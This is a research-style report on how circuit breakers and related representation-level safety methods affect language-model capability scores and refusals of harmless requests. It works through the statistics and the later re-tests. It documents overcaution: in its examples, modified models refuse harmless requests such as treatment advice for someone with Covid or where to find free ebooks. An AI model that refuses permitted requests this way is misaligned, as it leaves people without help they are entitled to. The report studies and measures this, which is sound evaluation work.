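# Capability evidence for safety methods that change a language model's internal representations

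## Interventions on internal activations and how their capability cost is measured

A representation-level intervention is a safety method that trains, edits or shifts a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input text and output text. Examples are circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, unlearning by misdirection and activation steering. Ordinary safety measures instead train the model on examples of good answers, or filter what users send and what the model returns. The papers that introduced the representation-level methods mostly report a gain in safety and little loss of capability. A small loss of capability on every request can outweigh a large gain in safety on rare ones, so for a company whose customers nearly all make harmless requests, the size of that loss largely determines whether a method is usable.

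### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the resulting vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every input.

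In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream itself does no computing. A layer has two parts, attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a block called the MLP, which works on each position separately. With h₀ for the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ for what the two parts of layer k add, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after n layers as

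hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ),

leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so an intervention at layer 10 reaches every later layer. Elhage and colleagues put the stream's size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many signals have to share the same dimensions, so an intervention meant to change one can disturb others. Some loss of capability is therefore likely, but its size has to be measured.

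Single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean anything alone, so researchers look for directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction v in activation space. Adding a multiple of v changes the model's behaviour with respect to the concept, and the projection v·h, where h is the activation vector, roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for this hypothesis for some concepts, but substantial evidence against it as a general rule. They use refusal as a cautionary example. A direction that increases or decreases refusal need not be the only place where the model represents it, so a method that acts on that direction may leave other routes to the same behaviour unchanged.

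### Retraining, steering and probing

Developers can use activations as a training target. They add to the training objective a loss (a quantity that training drives down) computed from the activations, where ordinary fine-tuning computes it from the output text. The usual form has two terms:

L = c₁ · L_change + c₂ · L_keep.

The training loss has two terms. L_change, computed on harmful text, falls as the activations there move away from their original values or towards a chosen target. L_keep, computed on harmless text known as the retain set, rises as the activations drift from those of the original model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of loss for representation rerouting (RR), and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) has the same two terms. In a related method, latent adversarial training (LAT),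 the developer disturbs the activations during training and trains the model to behave well regardless. All three methods produce new weights, which the model then uses for every request. How well they protect ordinary ability depends largely on the harmless text used in training. If the retain set contains no long Portuguese legal documents, no term in the loss directly protects the model's ability to handle them, though that ability may well survive because the documents resemble other text in the set.

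Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. If one set is harmful and the other harmless, the result is the refusal direction. An operator can lower α or turn steering off for individual requests, which isn't possible with retrained weights. But while steering is on, it also shifts the activations of harmless requests.

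A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model. The simplest kind computes a score s = w·h + b from the activations h at each token and raises an alarm when s passes a threshold. Zou and colleagues call this representation reading, in contrast to representation control. A probe cannot lower the model's own mathematics score, so any loss of usefulness comes from what the surrounding system does after an alarm. If the system cuts the answer off, each false alarm leaves a harmless request unanswered.

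### What a claim of little cost asserts

Zou and colleagues report that circuit breakers lower capability scores by less than 1 per cent. As in nearly all papers on such methods, the experimenters ran the original and modified models on the same tests and found only a small difference between their scores.

Researchers measuring the capability loss from an intervention must choose a baseline, tests and settings. The baseline may be the untouched model or one that has already had other safety training. A steering vector will look as if it reduces capability less at half strength than at full strength, and the comparison is fair only if the safety result comes from the same setting. Describing a loss as small also requires a unit. A fall in accuracy from 80 to 79.2 per cent is 0.8 of a percentage point, 1 per cent of the original score, and a 4 per cent rise in the number of wrong answers.

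The larger problem with most such claims is that they lack error bars. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, the literature has largely treated test scores as deterministic, even though two runs of the same model with randomly sampled answers can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. Reported error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

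An unchanged score is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. A test of ten questions would show no change under almost any intervention. To support a claim that an intervention causes little capability loss, the experimenter has to rule out a larger loss. In an equivalence test, the experimenter sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, then checks that the whole range of losses compatible with the data stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

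### The recurring tests

Much of the evidence comes from the six tests used in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, a public ranking of language models. The tests are MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. Papers often report all six scores and their average.

MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, counts 14,079 questions in the test set, while *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) counts 14,042. In the standard procedure, as the 2024 paper describes it, the evaluator puts the question and options into the prompt, appends each of the letters A to D in turn, and takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model doesn't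 write any text. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would get about 25%.

HellaSwag has 10,042 items, each asking the model to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. People get about 95 per cent right. These papers use the harder version of ARC, which has 1,165 grade-school science questions by Madaan and colleagues' count. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both benchmarks.

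TruthfulQA has 817 questions on topics where falsehoods are common online. The leaderboard's version scores the probability a model assigns to a list of true answers, as a share of the total it assigns to listed true and false answers, rather than scoring answers the model writes itself.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because models of the time still struggled with multi-step reasoning. The model writes out a solution, which usually takes two to eight calculations according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), and is scored correct only if its final answer matches exactly. Because one mistake along the way usually makes the final answer wrong, GSM8K is better than MMLU for detecting damage to a model's ability to write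 long answers.

MT-Bench, which is not part of the package, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. A strong language model rates the answers from 1 to 10. Zou and colleagues use MT-Bench to measure instruction-following.

Other tests measure over-refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless request. XSTest has 450 prompts, some of which only sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process) and some of which are unsafe. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford group that collects results item by item, lists the set as saturated, so it no longer separates good models well. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, generated 80,000 prompts in ten categories that models tend to refuse needlessly, marked about 1,000 of them as hard, and added 600 toxic prompts. Both sets include unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect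 score.

WildChat is a large collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and papers draw their own samples from it. Zou and colleagues took 500 English, non-toxic requests and counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. For models with circuit breakers, they also measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is, which can detect answers that break down into nonsense without containing a refusal phrase.

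### Standard errors, pairing and the minimum detectable difference

A model that gets 78.6 per cent on 1,319 problems would get a somewhat different figure on another 1,319 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from a very large pool, which makes the standard formulas of sampling available. For a test of n right-or-wrong questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

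SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Subtracting the scores of two independent runs, A for the original and B for the modified model, combines their errors:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ).

This treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. Normally they sit the same one, and the experimenter can compare them question by question. Let d be the difference on a single question: −1 if the modified model loses it, +1 if it gains it, 0 if nothing changes. Then

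SE(paired) = √( Var(d) / n ),

and when the total score hardly moves, Var(d) is almost exactly the share f of questions that change between right and wrong, so that SE(paired) ≈ √( f / n ). Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise.

Each of these standard errors gives a 95 per cent band and a minimum detectable difference. The band extends 1.96 standard errors either side of zero, and the observed difference would fall within it 95 per cent of the time if the modification did nothing. The minimum detectable difference is larger, because a true loss of 1.96 standard errors would produce an observed loss outside the band only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true loss must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

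Zou and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 78.6 per cent on GSM8K before representation rerouting and 78.5 per cent after. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of the first score is √(0.786 × 0.214 / 1,319), or 1.13 points, and that of an unpaired difference between the two scores is 1.60 points. The 95 per cent band therefore extends 3.1 points either side of zero. The minimum detectable difference is about 4.5 points, or 59 problems, and a real loss of that size would go undetected one time in five.

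If 10 per cent of the problems (132) change between right and wrong, the paired standard error is √(0.10 / 1,319), or 0.87 points. The band then narrows to 1.7 points and the minimum detectable difference falls to about 2.4. A loss of that size would occur if, for instance, 82 problems changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

| GSM8K at 78.6 per cent | Standard error | 95 per cent band | Minimum detectable difference |
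|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.60 points | ± 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Paired, 17 per cent of items change | 1.13 | ± 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Paired, 10 per cent change | 0.87 | ± 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Paired, 5 per cent change | 0.62 | ± 1.2 | 1.7 |

The 10 per cent is a reasonable assumption, but only results for the individual problems can replace it. The unpaired formula assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, in which case two models of this accuracy would disagree on about a third of the problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of d is close to p(1 − p), here about 17 per cent. A model and a lightly modified copy of it should disagree less often than that.

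For the observed fall of 0.1 of a point, the unpaired calculation gives a range from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 3.0. The paired calculation, under the 10 per cent assumption, gives a range from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 1.6. The same answers would therefore pass an equivalence test with a limit of 2 points only if the analysis is paired.

Some answers change between right and wrong for reasons unrelated to the intervention. A model that samples its answers at random may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise, to distinguish it from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions, and finds that it is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Experimenters can use more compute to reduce prediction noise, by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems,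 Wang puts the difference needed for significance at 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can even increase the remaining noise.

The formulas can also understate the error because they assume that the questions are independent. The true error is larger when several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. In one reading-comprehension test, Miller found it to be three times the naive figure. The formulas also apply to only one set of modified weights, and a developer who repeats the retraining with another random seed gets a different model with a different score. Madaan and colleagues measured this variation on ten models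 trained from scratch that differed only in the seed, and found a standard deviation of 0.57 points on MMLU and 0.80 on ARC. Scores presumably vary less after brief retraining of a finished model, but a single run cannot show how much less.

### A fall, a detectable fall and a fall that matters

Llama-3's reported GSM8K score fell by only one or two problems. The total can hide larger changes, because failing 66 problems the model used to solve and solving 66 it used to fail gives the same score as no change. The model would still be worse for a user whose problem is among the 66 it now fails.

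A test's ability to detect a drop in capability depends on the number of questions, the number of attempts per question and whether the answers are compared question by question. Experimenters can calculate this ability before running the test. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80 per cent probability requires 969 questions, on fairly favourable assumptions, and he suggests a minimum of 1,000 for new tests. GSM8K and ARC are only just above that minimum, while XSTest has 450 prompts. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many.

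A small standard error does not show that a benchmark measures what users need. MMLU has 14,000 questions, enough to detect quite small changes, but it measures only the probabilities a model assigns to four letters. An intervention could make long answers ramble, or make the model lose track of an instruction from ten messages earlier, without changing those probabilities. The prompts also differ from those that nearly all users write. On the leaderboard, each ARC question came after 25 solved examples, each HellaSwag item after ten, and each MMLU and GSM8K question after five. A benchmark can also overstate the harm an intervention does, since a real loss of two points on HellaSwag may make no difference to someone who uses the model to draft letters.

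## Circuit breakers: benchmark scores and refusals of harmless requests

Circuit breakers interrupt a harmful answer while the model is writing it. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to recognise a harmful request and decline, but if an unusual prompt gets past that step, nothing else stops the answer. In June 2024, Zou and colleagues at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published an alternative. They retrained models so that the activations behind harmful answers no longer resemble those in the original model, whatever prompt led to the answer. A model with circuit breakers may still begin a harmful answer, but the text soon turns into nonsense or a refusal.

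### Representation rerouting step by step

The training method, representation rerouting (RR), uses two sets of text. For the harmful set, the researchers had a model without safety training write short harmful requests in many categories and answers to them, then removed items that closely matched requests in their safety test. The retain set combines UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with the prompts from XSTest, an over-refusal test.

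Llama-3 needed two adjustments because it already refuses most plainly harmful requests. A harmful request in the training text could put the model into a refusing state, and the training would then disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer. The researchers therefore removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept the answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests normally. Without those refusals, the MT-Bench score fell.

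Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference. The other receives small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters, in every linear layer from 0 to 20, while its original weights stay fixed. At each step both copies read some harmful text and some text from the retain set, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. With h for an activation in the reference copy and h′ for the same activation in the modified copy, the two losses are

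L_change = max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text,

L_keep = ‖h − h′‖ on the retain set.

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering L_change turns the harmful activations until they are at right angles to their old direction. Turning them further doesn't lower L_change, because of the maximum with zero. L_keep is the distance between the two activations. RMU, the unlearning method Zou and colleagues started from, instead pushes activations towards a random vector. On Mistral, a version of circuit breakers with the random-vector loss scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, against 7.5 with the cosine loss.

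The weights on the two losses change during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_change + α(t/2T) · L_keep,

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α is 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3. At the start, all the weight is on disrupting harmful activations and none on preserving harmless ones. Halfway through, the split is three to one, and only at the last step are the two weights equal. Since a cosine and a distance are on different scales, equal weights need not mean equal influence. Still, the early steps change the model with little to hold it in place, and the later ones have to bring the harmless activations back.

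Zou and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, so a model saw at most 2,400 examples from either set. The run took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU, so other researchers could easily repeat it, and several did.

Neither loss measures whether answers are correct or text is fluent. The model keeps its abilities in mathematics and coding, and its general knowledge, only to the extent that holding activations steady at two layers on instructional conversations also preserves them on other inputs.

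### The benchmark scores

Zou and colleagues tested two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with seven or eight billion weights. They reported these scores before and after the training:

| Test | Mistral before | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
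| ARC | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Winogrande | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Average of the six below MT-Bench | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

The claim of a loss below 1 per cent holds for MT-Bench and the average, which fell on Llama-3 by 0.6 and 0.7 per cent of their original values. The claim does not hold for HellaSwag, which fell by 1.8 points (2.3 per cent of the original score) on Llama-3 and 2.2 points (2.6 per cent) on Mistral.

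HellaSwag has 10,042 items, so a fall of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two runs on Llama-3 are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.59 points, the observed fall is 3.1 standard errors, and the 95 per cent range for the true loss is 0.6 to 3.0 points. For Mistral, the standard error is 0.52 points, the fall is 4.2 standard errors, and the range is 1.2 to 3.2 points. A paired analysis would make both results clearer. If 10 per cent of the items changed between right and wrong, the standard error would drop to 0.32 points. The two models also come from different companies and were trained separately, so an unlucky random seed is a poor explanation.

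A 1.8-point fall on one of six tests lowers their average by only 0.3 points. On Mistral, a measurable loss on HellaSwag lowered the average by 0.37 points, but gains of 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.6 points on Winogrande raised it by 0.30, and those gains may not be real. The GSM8K gain amounts to about 16 problems out of 1,319, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so it is probably due to chance.

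Scores fell for both models on MMLU and HellaSwag, the only two of the six tests with 10,000 or more questions. On the other four, which are much smaller, scores moved in both directions by amounts within the noise. Llama-3 lost 0.6 points on MMLU, which is inside the 95 per cent band of 1.1 points for an unpaired comparison. But if only 5 per cent of its answers changed between right and wrong, the same loss would be about three standard errors in a paired comparison. Question-by-question results would show whether the loss is larger than noise.

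A later measurement suggests that the MMLU loss is small. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the circuit-breaker models released by Gray Swan with a rival method of their own. With circuit breakers, MMLU fell from 65.9 to 65.8 on Llama-3 and from 60.2 to 60.1 on Mistral. The average over eight tests fell from 67.1 to 66.5 on Llama-3 and from 59.2 to 58.9 on Mistral. The eight tests did not include HellaSwag, but they did include a coding test and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, neither of which the original paper had used. The results therefore give independent support to the claim that circuit breakers leave most measured ability intact.

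It is unclear why the HellaSwag score falls more than the others. The makeup of the retain set may be one reason. A model's HellaSwag score depends on the probabilities it gives to ordinary prose, but the retain set consists of conversations and short prompts. If RR slightly distorts those probabilities, no term in the loss directly opposes the change. Adding ordinary prose to the retain set and training again could test this explanation.

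MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few to measure losses of this size reliably. If the ratings of single questions had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each average would be 0.22, more than four times the reported drop of 0.05 on Llama-3. The researchers also used MT-Bench to compare variants of the method, so it may have been a protected benchmark, meaning one whose score is kept from falling because developers consult it while choosing settings. However, they chose the training settings using a safety test.

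### An unequal baseline and four separate models

The original paper compares circuit breakers with R2D2, a model from an earlier project that shared three of its authors. The project's team hardened R2D2 through adversarial training, which meant training it against attacks that they kept updating. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench and 61.2 on the six-test average, compared with 7.60 and 65.4 for the unmodified Mistral model. Adversarial training seems to lower benchmark scores substantially, while RR seems to leave them almost unchanged.

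But R2D2's developers trained it from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has had no training as a chat assistant, rather than from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Zou and colleagues note that R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning, that is, training on example answers. R2D2 scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU (61.3 against 59.1) and Winogrande, but much lower on TruthfulQA (45.5 against 66.8), which accounts for 3.6 of the 4.2 points between their averages. Much of the difference may therefore come from the rest of the two models' training rather than the adversarial part. Zou and colleagues also write that adversarial training lowers the MT-Bench score by over 8 per cent. A fall from 7.60 to 6.00 would be 21 per cent, so they presumably had another comparison in mind. A fair test would train the same base model twice, with and without the adversarial part, or apply each method to a copy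 of one model.

Cygnet, the paper's second main example, is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that scores higher than the original on both main measures, with 8.21 on MT-Bench and 71.9 on the benchmark average. Gray Swan made Cygnet by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, so its scores don't isolate the effect of circuit breakers. On HellaSwag, Llama-3 lost 1.8 points with RR alone, while Cygnet gained 4.0. On TruthfulQA, RR alone changed nothing, while Cygnet gained 8.3. Something else in Cygnet's training must have raised these scores, and it could also have offset a loss from the circuit breakers. The paper's table of refusals on harmless requests doesn't include Cygnet.

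The results on images and on function calling (having a model operate software tools) come from two further training runs. For images, the researchers retrained the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, placing adapters only in layers 14 to 16 and adding harmless image conversations to the retain set. The model's score went from 34.7 to 34.2 on MMMU, which tests understanding of images and text together, and from 79.2 to 79.3 on LLaVA-Wild, which tests visual conversation. For function calling, they retrained Llama-3 with harmless function calls in the retain set, and its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

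In both settings, a system prompt telling the model to avoid harm lowered the score more than circuit breakers did, to 75.9 on LLaVA-Wild and 72.0 on function calling. These results show that RR can preserve a skill when the retain set includes examples of it, but not that the text-only Llama-3, whose retain set had no function calls, can still use tools as well as before. A company would need all of these scores for the single set of weights it ships.

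### Refusals on real conversations

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still refuse more harmless requests, because benchmark questions rarely sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless English requests from WildChat. Llama-3 refused 11 of them (2.2 per cent) before circuit-breaker training and 31 (6.2 per cent) after it. The standard error of this 4.0-point rise is about 1.3 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's refusals rose from 10 to 17, which could be due to chance.

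The count of refusals is slightly uneven because the researchers applied their perplexity check only to the models with circuit breakers. The check is sensible because a circuit breaker that goes off by mistake often produces gibberish instead of an apology. But it could also count an odd but useful answer as a refusal, only in the modified models, which would make the rise in refusals look a little larger than it was.

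The researchers respond to the 4-point rise by noting that stricter models refuse far more. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, refused 20.6 per cent of the same requests, and R2D2 refused 10.6 per cent. The comparison with Claude shows that a company could sell a model with a much higher refusal rate. But it is of little use to a developer judging circuit breakers' effect on refusals, which is the difference between Llama-3 with and without them. In a service that received a million such requests a day, the rise would mean 40,000 more refusals a day.

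Claude's refusals also seem to have had other causes. An outside researcher later read WildChat requests that at least one of five models had refused, and found that many of the differences between the models came from company policy. For instance, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote them. Some of the responses counted as refusals were requests for clarification, or Claude replying that it was not an OpenAI model.

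### XSTest as training data

XSTest, normally the obvious second check on over-refusal, can't serve as one here because its prompts were in the retain set. Training held the model's activations on those prompts close to their original values, so an unchanged XSTest score mainly shows that the retain loss worked on its own training data.

Yousefpour and colleagues' tests of the released models show how misleading XSTest scores can be. The Llama-3 model with circuit breakers scored slightly better on XSTest than the original, 85.8 per cent against 85.1, a difference of three prompts in 450. They also tested harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes innocent requests written in the style of attempts to trick a model. The original Llama-3 complied with 92.0 per cent of these, and the circuit-breaker model with 52.4 per cent. On Mistral, compliance fell from 100 to 82 per cent,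 while the XSTest score again barely changed. The team reports a WildJailbreak sample of only 210 prompts, but Llama-3's fall of almost 40 points is about ten standard errors.

The same model, tested by the same team with GPT-4 as the automatic judge, showed no over-refusal on prompts it had been trained on and a great deal on other prompts.

### OR-Bench against WildChat

An earlier re-test had similar results. In July 2024, shortly after Gray Swan released its models, two outside researchers tested the Llama-3 version on a sample of prompts from OR-Bench, the machine-written over-refusal test. The version with circuit breakers refused 38.5 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent for the original Llama-3.

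Two readers soon asked why this result was so far from the WildChat result. One of them ran five models on both sets, using 200 harmless English requests from WildChat, and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were refusals.

| Model | Refused on WildChat (%) | Refused on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
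| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On WildChat, the re-test largely confirmed the original paper. Refusals rose by 3.5 points, which is only seven requests out of 200 and too few to mean much alone, but the rise is close to the 4.0 points that Zou and colleagues found on 500 requests. The model with circuit breakers refused less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus on WildChat, but more than four times as often on OR-Bench.

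The re-testers thought OR-Bench was the better measure for this kind of research. They believed most refusals on WildChat have nothing to do with detecting harm, so the few that do are hard to pick out from those about copyright or clarification. OR-Bench concentrates on requests where a safety method is likely to go wrong. They also thought the model now reacted more to alarming words than to the request's overall meaning. It refused to help someone who had Covid and could barely breathe, because the request ended by asking for treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused a WildChat user who wanted websites with free ebooks, whereas the original Llama-3 had suggested Project Gutenberg.

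Others disagreed because real users send requests like those in WildChat and hardly ever write like OR-Bench, whose prompts were generated to provoke needless refusals. One reader also doubted that refusing a suspiciously worded request is a fault. For example, refusing to explain how to install Python "without unauthorized access" may be no great loss. The model also did more than react to keywords, since it correctly refused harmful requests that contained no alarming words and harmful requests translated into French.

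The two sets of figures are compatible. If 12 per cent of WildChat requests were like those in OR-Bench, and circuit breakers affected no others, a rise of 34.5 points on that share would produce a rise of about 4 points overall. The two camps disagree about how to weigh an average over all users against the experience of a few. A developer of a general assistant could reasonably start from the WildChat figure. For a service aimed at nurses, criminal lawyers or drug counsellors, whose ordinary work is full of alarming words, the OR-Bench figure is probably the better estimate. The Covid example also makes it hard to hold users responsible for suspicious wording, since frightened people and people writing in a second language don't choose their words with a classifier in mind.

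These refusals also affect how to interpret the safety result. A developer can always make a model harder to misuse by having it refuse more doubtful requests, since it will then also refuse more of the dangerous ones. Part of the measured gain from circuit breakers may have come from this rather than from better recognition of harm. Finding out how much would require comparing methods at the same rate of over-refusal on borderline prompts. Zou and colleagues did roughly this when they compared circuit breakers with probes, matching the two on WildChat refusals, but few WildChat requests are borderline.

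### Results from retrained circuit breakers

Two tests of the released Llama-3 weights found that refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose by 35 to 40 points. Teams that trained their own circuit breakers found smaller increases, at least with the usual kind of training data.

Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker models for 200 steps on a broader mixture of data, including UltraChat and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset in which some harmless requests imitate attacks. Their Llama-3 model complied with 89.2 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, close to the original model's 92.0 and far above the released circuit-breaker model's 52.4. Its average resistance to attack was about the same as the released model's, so on Llama-3 the released model's heavy over-refusal had added very little protection. Their Mistral model complied with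 97.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, against 82 for the released version, but gave clearly weaker protection.

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept closer to the original recipe and tested over-refusal on the XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest prompt sets. With the original kind of harmful data, refusals on Llama-3 rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the set. Refusals rose much further when the team added harmful answers from multi-turn conversations to protect the model against that kind of misuse.

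| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | Harmless prompts | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | WildChat, 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Released weights, July 2024 re-test | OR-Bench sample | 4.0 | 38.5 |
| Released weights, tested by Yousefpour and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 8.0 | 47.6 |
| Retrained by Yousefpour and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| Retrained by Lu and colleagues | OR-Bench | 8.0 | 14.3 |
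| Retrained by Lu and colleagues | PHTest | 13.7 | 26.0 |
| The same, with multi-turn data | OR-Bench | 8.0 | 36.0 |
| The same, with multi-turn data | PHTest | 13.7 | 52.0 |

The two WildJailbreak rows count every prompt the model did not comply with as a refusal. The samples and judges differ between rows, so small differences mean little. The range is still too wide to be noise, which suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the training data and settings, and that no single figure describes how much over-refusal circuit breakers cause.

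Capability scores changed far less than refusal rates in the same experiments. With the original kind of data, Lu and colleagues found that Llama-3's score went from 68.3 to 68.1 on MMLU, from 79.1 to 78.5 on GSM8K, and from 59.2 to 59.8 on HumanEval, a programming test. Even with the multi-turn data, when the model refused half of the harmless PHTest prompts, MMLU and GSM8K each fell by only 0.6 points. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, refusals on PHTest rose from 4 to 64 per cent, while GSM8K stayed level and HumanEval rose by three points. A developer who tested only knowledge, mathematics and coding would have missed this increase in refusals.

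Other safety training methods can also lower benchmark scores or increase refusals of harmless requests. Lu and colleagues also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3 on multi-turn examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals on PHTest rose to 57 per cent, slightly more than with circuit breakers, though on OR-Bench they rose only to 22 per cent. The GSM8K score fell by 2.9 points and the HumanEval score by 4.9 points, or eight problems. In Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, preference training, in which a model learns to favour a safe answer over an unsafe one, left Llama-3 complying with only 28.4 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Compared with these alternatives, circuit breakers seem to preserve capability well, but their rate of over-refusal seems typical.

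### What a better retain set can repair

Lu and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to how close different requests are in activation space. Asking what methamphetamine does to the human body is harmless, but it produces activations close to those of harmful requests about the drug. Training that disrupts the harmful activations also disrupts nearby ones, unless data in the retain set preserves them. UltraChat contains plenty of ordinary conversation, but the activations for it are far from the harmful ones and would have been preserved anyway.

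To reduce refusals of harmless requests, they first added up to 500 harmless but risky-sounding prompts, with helpful answers, to the retain set. They then added a third loss, which pushes the activations of refusals away from those of such harmless prompts. On Llama-3 with multi-turn data, the first step cut the refusal rate on OR-Bench from 36 to 11.7 per cent, and the second cut it to 8.0 per cent, the original model's level. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval scores hardly changed.

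The OR-Bench figure has the same weakness as the XSTest score in the original paper, because the added prompts came from OR-Bench's own collection. The team removed the test items, but the training and test prompts still had a common origin. The other test sets provide better evidence. On PHTest, refusals fell from 52 to 29 per cent, still twice the original rate. On Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the added prompts alone reduced OR-Bench refusals from 34 to 6 per cent but barely changed XSTest refusals, and OKTest refusals rose by two percentage points. Lu and colleagues suspect the results differ because machines wrote the prompts in OR-Bench and PHTest, while people wrote those in XSTest and OKTest. The third loss helped more widely, cutting XSTest refusals on Qwen from 18 to 10 per cent.

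As the team added more harmless examples, the model generally refused fewer harmless prompts but also became easier to misuse. With 500 such examples and no third loss, most of the protection against multi-turn misuse was gone.

### Reasoning models

Lu and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to two small reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its output. Refusals stayed below 10 per cent on all four sets of prompts, but circuit breakers also did little to stop these models from giving harmful answers.

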